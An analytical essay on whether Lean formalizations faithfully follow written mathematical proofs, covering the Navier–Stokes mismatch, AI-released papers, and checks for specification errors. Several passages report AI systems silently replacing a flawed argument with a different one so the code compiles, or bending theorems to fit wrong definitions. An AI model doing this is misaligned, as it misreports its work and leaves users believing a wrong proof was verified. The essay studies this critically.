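Formalization can establish a theorem by any route that works, or it can test a particular written argument step by step. The Liquid Tensor Experiment did the latter. In December 2020, Peter Scholze proposed formalizing a proof of his own that he still had doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the formalization in July 2022 and made only minor corrections, according to slides from Lean (2026). *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) recommends formalization to anyone unsure of a proof, because the attempt can show where the argument fails.

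This test works only if the code follows the written argument, and the people writing the code may have good reasons to use a different one. Lee describes a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres. Part of her proof rests on technical results that could have taken a long time to formalize, so the team found a more direct proof of the same claim. The code therefore doesn't test that part of her paper. The team says so, but an AI system may use a different argument without telling anyone.

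### A wrong factorisation that disappears

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* separated proving a given statement from translating a whole text, show this with a small example. They wrote a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that the product can't be negative because neither factor is.

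The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The next step is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative for x ≥ −1.

Bastounis and colleagues gave the bad proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean, as code that compiles. The model found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Such a proof can look like this:

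```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have had `(x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2` in the second line, and `ring` would have failed there. Lean can catch the mistake only if the code states the mistaken step. The model could not write code that both followed the argument and compiled, as requested, so it wrote code that compiled. The written proof is still wrong, and a user who hears only that the code compiled will probably think the proof was right.

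A stronger tactic would leave even less of the argument in the code. `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1)]` proves the claim in one line by multiplying (x − 1)² ≥ 0 by x + 1 ≥ 0, so the code doesn't need to state a factorisation.

The code can also leave out a correct argument. In the second example, the theorem is that the trace of A² is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. The written proof diagonalises A and shows that the trace is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof skips the diagonalisation and shows that the trace is the sum of the squared entries. Both proofs are right, and the Lean version is simpler. But a physicist may care about the eigenvalues, which could be the energy levels of a system, and the code doesn't verify the formula that relates them to the trace.

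The compile-and-repair loop explains both cases, because a repaired or replaced argument counts as a success. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if the written proof is wrong, the loop gives the AI system an incentive to find a different one.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can "blow up", meaning a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. The company published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. The code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, lists two theorems, both of which hold for every positive viscosity. One is that, for a fluid that fills all of space, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The other is a similar result for flows that repeat in space.

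The blow-up theorem is proved. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code establishes the theorem. A separate dispute concerns whether it is the theorem people had wanted. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". Bastounis and colleagues instead ask whether the code confirms the written paper.

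The main example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a function of two periodic variables and N is the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the solution φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of the derivatives of F. In the paper, derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough, but the closest theorem in the code requires derivatives up to order m + 5.

Both proofs expand F as a sum of waves with frequencies k, but they add up the waves differently, which is where the extra derivative comes from. Solving for φ means dividing each wave's coefficient by a number that can be as small as about 1/|k|, which can multiply the coefficient by up to about |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ adds another m factors of |k|, while each derivative of F that the lemma assumes offsets one factor.

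| | Paper | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of \|k\| gained from F | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Powers lost to the division and the m derivatives | m + 1 | m + 1 |
| Size of the terms left to add up | 1/\|k\|³ | 1/\|k\|⁴ |

In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r is roughly proportional to r, so the sum of 1/|k|³ behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. With one derivative fewer, it would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. The paper uses the smallest whole number of derivatives that this method allows. The code uses one more because it relies on an auxiliary theorem that uses the fourth power.

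The code's estimate is weaker because it requires stronger assumptions about F to reach the same kind of conclusion. If F is a wave that oscillates 100 times per period, each further derivative multiplies its size by 2π × 100, or about 628, so the code's bound is larger by that factor, ignoring constants.

The mismatch doesn't affect the blow-up theorem. The functions in the lemma are smooth, so they have derivatives of every order, and the proof in the code evidently works with m + 5. It also isn't evidence against m + 4, which the calculation above supports if the paper's bound on the division is right. But anyone who wants to use the sharper estimate has to rely on the paper, because this Lean theorem doesn't establish it.

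In the other example, the code and the paper differ in both the bound and the method. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure as part of a proof that two solutions of the same problem must coincide. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The code's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and there is no easy way to convert it into the paper's. The paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The code uses an easier fact about the same operator, which introduces an extra derivative into the bound. In one respect the code proves more, since its bound holds at every moment and the paper's only at almost every moment.

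Bastounis and colleagues call both cases mistranslations. That is fair if OpenAI meant the code to reproduce the paper's argument, which isn't clear. The repository describes its contents as "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper, and "results" could mean the main theorems or every numbered lemma.

Press coverage confused this further. In an article for the news site El-Balad, Reed (2026) writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical. The headline also mentions a "proof error", which is misleading because the code contains a valid proof of a weaker lemma. Hansen was more careful, telling the press that the team was calling the written proof neither wrong nor correct, and that both versions might well solve the problem.

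OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. Reed left open whether the company would revise the code or defend it. OpenAI could also change the paper to m + 5, if the later steps allow that, or add a note listing the differences.

GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to find each mismatch, after the researchers had pointed it to the right place and told it what they suspected. Confirming the findings by hand took much longer. Bastounis and colleagues suspect there are more, and from a preliminary look they think substantial mismatches are very likely in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations.

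Bastounis and colleagues object to having an AI system translate the accepted Lean proof back into English, because somebody would have to check that the new text matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original paper. The second check is necessary only to validate the original paper's reasoning. If the goal is a correct, readable proof, the new text can replace the old one, and only the first check is needed.

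Another approach is to keep the code close to the paper from the start. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that ties each Lean declaration to a passage of the source. A language model sends each statement back for redrafting until it rates the statement as faithful. This could catch an m + 5 where the paper has m + 4. The system tests more of the argument when the text is divided more finely, since a step that never becomes a separate statement can still change unnoticed.

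### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every text faithfully, because the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

Their argument begins with an imaginary textbook. It defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, it doesn't, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean still accepts a translation, shown here in simplified form:

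```lean
noncomputable def n_e : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r_e : ℚ := 1 / (n_e + 1)

theorem square_identity : (r_e + 1) ^ 2 = r_e ^ 2 + 2 * r_e + 1 := by
  ring
```

`sInf` gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. So `n_e` is 0 and `r_e` is 1. The `ring` proof doesn't depend on either value, because the identity holds for any number.

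Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator would have to refuse this text. To know when to refuse, it would have to determine, for any equation the textbook might contain, whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. Even for a single n, deciding whether the equation has a solution can be as hard as the halting problem, because any program can be encoded as an equation in nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops. A machine that could answer every halting question would still search forever if there were no such n, because it would have infinitely many values to check, and the paper proves that no other method would let it succeed in every case. Definitions that alternate more times between "for every" and "there is" make the problem harder still, with no upper limit.

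This conclusion depends on a demanding idea of a translator. It has to handle every text, always give an answer, and refuse whenever a definition refers to nothing. The requirement to refuse is the most doubtful of these, because a translator can turn the existence of n into a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem square_identity' (n : ℕ) (r : ℚ)
    (hn : IsLeast {k : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ k} n)
    (hr : r = 1 / (n + 1)) :
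    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
  ring
```

The translator can write this without knowing whether n exists. If it doesn't, the theorem is vacuous, but a reader can at least see from `hn` what to check. Bastounis and colleagues could object that the textbook takes the existence of n for granted, whereas this version only supposes it. The translator could then add the existence of n to the conclusion, which would make the statement false if n doesn't exist. Either way, the hard question of whether n exists is left to the author, who should have proved that it does before using it. A human reader of the textbook couldn't settle that question in general either.

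The other two requirements make this a worst-case result. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no method works for all programs. Similarly, a translator that may answer "I can't tell" doesn't contradict the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would often have to give that answer. The theorem gives no error rate for ordinary texts, whose authors usually define things they know to exist. It also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatch, since comparing m + 4 with m + 5 doesn't involve an unsolvable problem.

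The practical failures that Bastounis and colleagues cite are better evidence that translating whole texts is currently difficult. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Members of the Lean community soon disputed this. Jack McCarthy examined one book, in which Meta had counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved exactly the parts already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

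### Code that leaves out the main theorem

Sometimes the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people counted the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could check the solutions.

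Buzzard reports on Xena that around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13%, have code that neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had said only that the code goes with the paper. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

Buzzard's example is a paper on Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The conjecture predicts that the multiplicity of a ring, a whole number that measures how singular a point is, cannot fall when one passes to a certain kind of larger ring. The paper claims to prove this without restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. The accepted code therefore supports the corollary, while the conjecture still depends on the written proof. OpenAI could prevent most misunderstandings by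 stating next to each paper which theorem the code proves.

The written proofs need checking. OpenAI has since retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. In a paper with code, a mistake like that might go unnoticed for longer, because the AI system could have corrected it only in the code, as it did with the polynomial.

### What readers reuse

A mathematician can cite a theorem without ever using its proof, and for that purpose accepted code is enough. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that people wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for new techniques they could apply elsewhere. If readers trusted a faulty written proof because the code compiled, they would learn techniques that don't work.

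Physicists depend even more on what comes before the final result. They take a formula from the middle of a derivation, or an approximation with its stated error, and use it for a different system. Suppose that a paper derives the speed at which a dropped stone lands. It gives the time of the fall from height h as √(h/(2g)) and multiplies that by 2g to get the final speed, √(2gh). The time is half the correct value and the factor 2g is twice the correct one, so the errors cancel and the speed is right. An AI system then proves the speed formula in Lean by a different route, as happened in some of the FormalPhysics proofs, using conservation of energy without mentioning time. The formal statement is faithful and the proof is valid, but a reader who uses the paper's formula for the time will calculate that a 20-metre fall takes about one second instead of two.

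Approximations can lose their error bounds in the same way. In the earlier Trotterization example, the error after m steps is at most K/m, so if K is 5, 500 steps keep the error to at most 0.01. Suppose a paper derives this bound but its code proves only that the error approaches zero as m grows. Both the derivation and the code support the conclusion that the simulation works in the limit, but someone deciding how many steps to run needs the value of K, which the accepted code doesn't provide.

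## Which checks find a specification error?

A specification error that leaves the statement true causes no error message, so somebody has to look for it. Many checks use Lean to prove something else about the statement, such as its negation. These checks rarely raise false alarms, but they find only a small share of the errors. AI reviewers find far more errors but also raise many false alarms.

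### Trying to prove the negation

If a statement is false, its negation is true, and a prover may manage to prove that instead. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which allows zeros, takes two lines to refute:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  intro h
  exact h 3 0 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

*FaithformBench* (2026) gives a prover both the statement and its negation, and records the result as proved, refuted or inconclusive. The prover is a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and gets only two attempts, so the result is presumably inconclusive for many harder statements.

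An AI agent can also search for counterexamples. In the geometry project described in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), one agent starts by assuming that a proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrongly scoped. It checks endpoints and degenerate cases, and looks for missing "not zero" conditions. Where possible, it writes the counterexample as Lean code, which a supervising agent reruns before anything changes. According to the paper, a failed search is not evidence that the statement is true.

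*Goedel-Architect* (2026), a prover that splits each problem into smaller lemmas, applies the test to lemmas it has made up. On 292 of 672 PutnamBench problems, it proved the negation of at least one of its own lemmas. In one of the paper's examples, the counterexample showed that a hypothesis was missing, and the system then added it.

Trying to prove a statement's negation can only show that the statement is false, so this test is useful only before Lean has accepted a proof of the statement. After that, the statement is known to be true, barring a kernel bug.

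### Are the hypotheses consistent?

To test whether a theorem is vacuous, one keeps the hypotheses, replaces the conclusion with `False`, and tries to prove the result. The earlier four-line proof for the number operator already does this, since it derives a contradiction from the assumption that qp − pq = i for complex numbers and never uses the conclusion.

If an automatic prover derives a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses, the theorem is vacuous, but failing to derive one doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent. For example, a prover limited to a few seconds is unlikely to find the contradiction in the theorem about the Fresnel integral.

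Giving an example that satisfies the hypotheses is a better check. For `distance_from_rest`, x(t) = t², v(t) = 2t and a = 2 satisfy all four, so the theorem isn't vacuous. The example should be typical. A cart that never moves, with x, v and a all 0, also satisfies the hypotheses but is much less reassuring. One example also doesn't show that the hypotheses can be satisfied in other cases. The theorem about a weighted sum of quantum operations holds for four operations but is vacuous for three, and an author who tested only four would have missed this.

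### Known numbers and known consequences

Another check is to evaluate the code where the answer is known. Kirchhoff's law with the ends of its range swapped fails at once if every current is 1, because the ten currents should add up to 10. The subtraction in the false Goldbach theorem is just as easy to test:

```lean
#eval ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc (10 : ℕ) 1, 1    -- 0, should be 10
#eval (3 + 3) - 20                      -- 0, should be -14
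```

Lean can't simply print the value of a function on the real numbers, so the author has to prove the value in a small test lemma. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to supply such lemmas with every new definition. The library had 2,144 test statements and 608 statements of basic properties when the paper appeared, together 36.4% of its contents.

How much the choice of test matters depends on the error. The function `gamma` gives the right value at rest and at 0.8c, and it correctly grows without bound as v approaches c. Only a test at v = c or above reveals that it returns zero there. Almost any test would expose the error in the pendulum formula with the exponent `1/2`. Four times the length should double the period, but in Lean the period stays the same.

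*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from numbers to theorems. Each of its 178 advanced problems comes with "shadows", consequences of the intended theorem that together are equivalent to it. A generated statement passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. For the problem about weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27, one shadow could be that every weight can be balanced, and another that no weight can be balanced in two ways. Aristotle's version, which left out uniqueness, would imply the first but not the second.

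All the shadows are proved theorems, and any statement implies a proved theorem, so Lean could accept even "2 + 2 = 4 implies the shadow" from somebody who proved the shadow from scratch. The test still works because its authors fix a short proof of each implication in advance, and a statement about something else would not fit into that proof. In 77.1% of cases the proof is a single `exact`, the tactic that supplies a finished proof term.

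The verdicts matched expert judgement in 98.8% of cases. BEq+, an older method that tries to prove the generated statement equivalent to one reference version, matched it in 80.6%, and checking only that the statement compiled matched it in 17.8%. Most of the generated statements were wrong, so a test that rejected everything would also have scored fairly well. The newer method also needs a correct reference version for each problem. Han and colleagues had to withdraw one topology problem because its reference version contained an error.

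### Deleting a hypothesis

If a theorem's proof still works without one of its hypotheses, either the hypothesis is superfluous or the theorem doesn't say what its author thinks. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, a tool for people who review Lean statements, use a function that moves a whole number into the interval from `lo` to `hi`. Here it is with two theorems, without their proofs:

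```lean
def clamp (lo hi x : ℤ) : ℤ := max lo (min hi x)

theorem clamp_le_hi (lo hi x : ℤ) (h : lo ≤ hi) : clamp lo hi x ≤ hi
theorem lo_le_clamp (lo hi x : ℤ) (h : lo ≤ hi) : lo ≤ clamp lo hi x
```

When a reviewer deletes `h`, the tool reruns the original proof, tries nine automatic provers, and searches for a counterexample. For `clamp_le_hi`, it finds the counterexample lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, where the function returns 1 although the upper limit is 0, so the theorem needs `h`. The original proof of `lo_le_clamp` still works without `h`, so that theorem doesn't need it.

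If a proof breaks when a hypothesis is removed, the hypothesis may still be unnecessary, because there may be another proof that doesn't use it. One of the tool's examples is the theorem that n ≤ n² for every natural number n, with the unnecessary hypothesis 0 ≤ n. The original proof cites the hypothesis and fails without it, but `nlinarith` can prove the theorem without it.

This check would have revealed several of the earlier faults. The proof of the false Goldbach theorem doesn't use the hypothesis that n is even, and the proof of the CombiBench theorem about periodic words doesn't use the hypothesis that N is a period. In the Trotter task, choosing K = m·f(m) uses no facts about the quantum system, so every hypothesis about that system would be unnecessary.

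The test is misleading when the author has assumed the conclusion. If someone deletes `hDivThm` from `C5_gauss_from_poisson`, the proof breaks and Lean can find a counterexample. The hypothesis is essential, but only because it assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove.

### Warnings from the code itself

The list of lemmas that `simp?` prints can show that a proof succeeded for an unintended reason. For the particle with zero energy, the list would include `div_zero` or the corresponding lemma for reciprocals, `inv_zero`. Neither belongs in an argument about a moving particle. But the list covers only what `simp` did, not what `omega` or `grind` did elsewhere in the proof, and a lemma that looks suspicious can be legitimate. For example, the proof by induction that sums the numbers from 0 to n − 1 correctly uses a lemma about empty sums.

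Static checkers examine the statement without needing a proof. For each risky operation, the checkers from the benchmark audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues use three simple tactics to try to prove the condition that makes it safe, and print a warning only if all three fail. A hypothesis 0 < b therefore prevents a warning about a / b.

Such a checker should warn about both `gamma` and the false Goldbach theorem. It would find nothing wrong with the current law, since none of the 12 checkers looks for a range with its ends swapped. Another of the 12 looks for variables that a statement introduces and never uses. It could have caught a mistake that Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, found in an AI-written statement about complex logarithms. The code introduced an arbitrary loop, as the textbook does, but the condition didn't use the loop and was always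 true.

The simple tactics prove only about 60% of the conditions that do hold, so many warnings are false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 filter the warnings for ProverBench, which cut them from 427 to 277. They report that the filter removed no confirmed problems. On a hand-labelled sample, however, the same model dismissed 7 of 42 real problems.

### How many errors do automatic tests find?

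Che and colleagues ran three tests on 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The tests were a search for a counterexample, an attempt to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and the deletion of each hypothesis in turn. A test typically took a third of a second per statement.

| What counts as an alarm | Alarms | Alarms that matched the label | Share of unfaithful statements found |
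|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or contradiction | 47 | 45 (96%) | 5% |
| The same, or an unnecessary hypothesis | 85 | 75 (88%) | 8% |

The two mismatches in the first row were probably labelling mistakes. Both statements are versions of a number theory exercise and were labelled faithful, but they are false for n = 0. Most of the additional mismatches in the second row were unnecessary but harmless hypotheses in faithful statements.

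A failure on these tests is therefore almost certainly worth acting on, but a pass is very weak evidence that a statement is faithful. More than nine in ten unfaithful statements passed, because they were true and consistent but expressed a different claim from the original. The code of such a statement contains no error by itself, so finding the mistake requires comparing it with the original text or with a correct formal version of that text.

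### Comparing with a trusted copy

If a correct formal statement already exists, nobody has to read the one in the submission. Lean's *Comparator* takes a challenge file, which the judge controls, and a solution file. The challenge contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the solution should contain the same statement with a real proof. The tool builds the solution in a sandbox and checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use. It then checks which axioms the proof uses and has the kernel check the proof again.

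Locking the theorem statement stops a prover from changing it. Che and colleagues built a similar lock into their tool and tested it on 50 theorems that they had altered, for example by deleting a hypothesis. Most of the altered theorems were false. A language model had to prove each one without changing the statement. It usually gave up, but in one run it put the missing hypothesis back, and the tool rejected the file.

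The comparison can be too strict. Rute noted in the Zulip Chat Archive that all such tools reject solutions over tiny differences in syntax in some edge cases. The comparison also doesn't prevent cheating on problems where the solver has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Lean gives an example in which the solver must state whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false and prove the answer. A cheat could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. A person or another program has to rule out such answers.

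The more serious limitation is that somebody has to write the challenge correctly. The false Goldbach theorem passed a comparator service because the target contained the same faulty subtraction. OpenAI's code for the paper on Lech's conjecture proves only a corollary. According to a link on Xena, that code is a file in a folder of comparator challenges. A match would confirm only that OpenAI had proved the corollary. Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in a statement can let someone prove a claim "on a technicality", particularly if an AI system wrote the statement.

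Mathlib contains trusted statements of a few famous conjectures, but not of most results. For the rest, the Lean community's guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the code matches the claim.

### Translating the code back into words

AI systems can also compare the text with the code. The simplest way is to show a model both and ask whether they match, but the model may then read the intended meaning into the code. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) therefore adds a blind check, in which one model sees only the Lean code and describes it in words, and this description is then compared with the textbook.

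Translating the formal statement back into English should expose a missing half of a problem, since a translator that hasn't seen the original can't restore the missing part. This check is less reliable for small slips. For example, "The sum of the currents from 10 to 1 is zero" is a literal translation of the faulty current law and sounds fine. Suggestive names can also give away the intended meaning, so it would help to replace names like `energy` or `adag` with neutral ones before translating.

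The judge has to compare the code with the original text. One of the collections in that study lacked its textbook sentences, so for 1,834 of its 1,864 entries the judge used a description that the same AI system had written. According to the paper, this mostly tests whether the system is consistent with itself.

### How good are AI reviewers?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 92 problems with known errors or corrections. For each problem, a model decided whether each of six kinds of error was present, for a total of 552 judgements.

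| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 87% | 91% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 30% | 24% |
| Score for wrong definitions | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Score for missing or extra conditions | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Score for formalization errors | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Each score combines the first two measures for one kind of error, and a perfect score is 1. Both models did badly on formalization errors, in which the code contains every part of the problem but combines them wrongly, for example in contradictory hypotheses. GPT-5.2 did even worse on mistakes in the original problem, scoring 0.10.

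GPT-5.2's rates and its overall accuracy of 54.6% imply that it flagged roughly 320 items, about 77 of them correctly, and cleared about 230, fewer than ten of them wrongly. It judged poorly overall but was still useful as a filter, because people could have skipped most of what it cleared. Some of the false alarms may have been real errors that it put in the wrong category.

In one newer test, the open model Qwen3.5-122B judged the statements in the *ProofPatch* study with 84.5% accuracy. About 90% of its flags on textbook exercises were correct, but only 40 of its 78 flags on graduate-level statements were. Showing it the automatic test results barely changed its accuracy (84.0%), because it had already flagged most of the statements that failed those tests.

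Zhang and colleagues accept a statement only if it compiles and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both score it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of Aristotle's output, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. The majority confirmed about 96% of the acceptances but only about 77% of the rejections.

The result changed when GPT-5.2 judged statements from two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the statements that compiled, but a second review by newer models found translation errors in only four of those. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one version of a statement and rejected another that Lean could prove equivalent.

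The judge hadn't become worse. Suppose that it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones:

| In 1,000 statements | 30% unfaithful | 1% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 270 | 9 |
| False alarms | 70 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 79% | 8% |

As the translating system improves, an alarm from the same judge becomes less likely to be right. This also explains much of the gap between the studies. About 60% of the statements in the *ProofPatch* study were unfaithful, so its alarms were much more likely to be right than they would be on the output of a good current model.

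### Does reuse protect a definition?

Yin and colleagues rely on a different kind of evidence for AxQM, their quantum computing library. Many of its proofs use the same definitions. For the median textbook item, at least one other item uses 84% of the same code, and as many as 159 items depend on one of the Pauli matrices, which are basic operations on a quantum bit. An error in such a definition would have had to go undetected in all those proofs. Yin and colleagues say this reuse limits the kinds of error that can remain but doesn't guarantee correctness.

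Proving theorems about a definition exposes any error that makes one of those theorems false. If `One` and `Two` are both defined as 0, `One + One = Two` can still be proved, and the error may go unnoticed until someone needs `One < Two` and can't prove it. Having a theorem that is true for the right definition and false for the wrong one matters much more than the number of theorems.

Suppose someone defined the Pauli matrix Y with the wrong sign. Its square would still be the identity, its eigenvalues would still be 1 and −1, and XY = −YX would still hold. Proving more theorems like these would not reveal the error, but a theorem that depends on the sign, such as XY = iZ, would fail. Textbooks normally include that one, so this error would probably be found soon.

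Other wrong definitions can survive any amount of reuse, such as those that differ from the right definition only for inputs that no theorem covers. Che and colleagues replaced `max lo (min hi x)` in their example with `min hi (max lo x)`, and every proof in the file still compiled. The two agree whenever lo ≤ hi, but for lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7 the first gives 5 and the second 0. Similarly, a thousand theorems about particles slower than light would not reveal what value `gamma` takes at the speed of light.

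Reuse also does little to check the theorems at the end of the chain, which nobody has cited yet. For example, better definitions would not have fixed either of the two faulty quantum tasks that Yin and colleagues found in another benchmark. The quantifiers in the Trotter task would still have been in the wrong order, and the phase-estimation task would still have assumed what the circuit does.

Finally, the proofs have to be written independently of the definition they test. If one AI system writes both and a theorem cannot be proved, the system may change the theorem to fit a wrong definition instead of correcting the definition. The theorem then counts as further support for the wrong definition. The 84% figure is a weak measure for a similar reason. It includes even code shared with only one other item, which could be the next exercise in the same chapter, with the same misreading.

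### What does it cost to read a statement?

Someone has to read the code that no check can verify. At one minute per line, one person would need about 93 hours to read the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, and would have to know both Lean and group theory. Buzzard reports that these definitions are among more than 250,000 lines that the statement imports from an AI-generated library.

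That is an extreme case, but smaller ones are also hard. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a forum discussion, Timothy Chow argues that an average referee will find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of a lemma in a preprint is the same lemma, even if the author cooperates. Elliot Glazer adds that the best advice for the referee is probably to consult a Lean expert.

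Experts disagree too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, any two of the three reviewers gave the same verdict in only 76 to 91% of cases. One statement was that every nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In Lean, the inverse of a non-invertible matrix is 0 by default, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions and the Lean translation is false. The reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. Trying to prove the negation could have revealed the error.

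People may also have to repeat the reading, because changing a definition can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, even when the theorem's own text stays the same. Che and colleagues examined 229 edits to Mathlib files that contained 12,898 theorems in total. In 118 cases the statement or a definition behind it had changed, and comparing only the statements' text would have missed 78 of them. Their tool stores a fingerprint of each approved statement and its definitions, so people need to reread only what has changed.

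As long as nobody has carefully checked the definitions behind the classification, Buzzard is probably right that Axiom's proof is the best evidence for its statement. But the proof can't rule out a faulty definition that lets extra groups onto the list.

A natural remedy is to prove the converse as well, that every group on the list is finite and simple. Together, the two theorems would show that the list contains the finite simple groups and nothing else, but they could still miss a bad definition. If the code defined a sporadic group as "any finite simple group that is not in one of the other families", both theorems would hold and the classification would be a tautology. There is no sign that Axiom's code does this, but someone has to look briefly at the definitions to rule it out. Much of the remaining checking can use known numbers. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920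 elements, and a proof that the group in the code has exactly that many would be better evidence that the definition is correct than another theorem that merely mentions the group.

### Which check finds which error?

The table applies the checks to examples from earlier sections. The last column was easy to fill in with hindsight, but an author has to think of the revealing case without knowing what is wrong.

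| Error | Prove the negation | Derive a contradiction | Delete a hypothesis | Static checker for undefined operations | A case or consequence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros allowed | Yes | No | No | No | a = b = c = 0 |
| Number operator with qp − pq = i for complex numbers | No | Yes | No | No | No numbers q and p satisfy the hypothesis |
| Gauss's law with the divergence theorem assumed | No | No | No | No | Nobody can apply it to an actual field without first proving the divergence theorem |
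| Trotter error with K chosen after m | No | No | Yes | No | An error of m² also passes |
| Particle with zero energy | No | No | Yes, its mass need not be positive | Yes | γ at v = c |
| Goldbach with subtraction that stops at 0 | No | No | Yes, n need not be even | Yes | 3 + 3 passes for n = 20 |
| Current law with the range reversed | No | No | No | No | Ten currents of 1 add up to 0 |
| Number operator for complex numbers, without the relation | No | No | No | No | The lowest energy is 0 instead of ½ |
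| Weighing problem without uniqueness | No | No | No | No | It doesn't imply that there is only one way |

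## What more is needed before an accepted proof supports a physical claim?

A formal statement can pass all these checks and still be wrong about nature, because it is only about mathematical objects. Take the claim that a weight on a one-metre string swings there and back in about two seconds. Textbooks give the time as 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g the strength of gravity. A Lean theorem could state that every solution of θ″ = −(g/L)θ, where θ is the angle of the string, repeats after that time. Five premises connect an accepted proof of this theorem to the weight.

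| Premise | In the example | What supports it | Can a proof assistant check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel is right | The theorem follows from its hypotheses | Rechecks by independent kernels | Largely |
| The formal statement is faithful to the mathematics | The code contains this equation and this period | People who read the code, and tests on known cases | In part |
| The mathematics models the system | The weight moves like a point on a circle under constant gravity | Experience with similar systems, or a derivation from a more basic theory | No |
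| The hypotheses and approximations hold in the stated regime | The swings are small and air resistance is negligible | An error bound, and a measurement of how far the weight swings | The error bound, but not the measurement |
| Observation agrees | A stopwatch shows about two seconds | Measurements, with their uncertainty | No |

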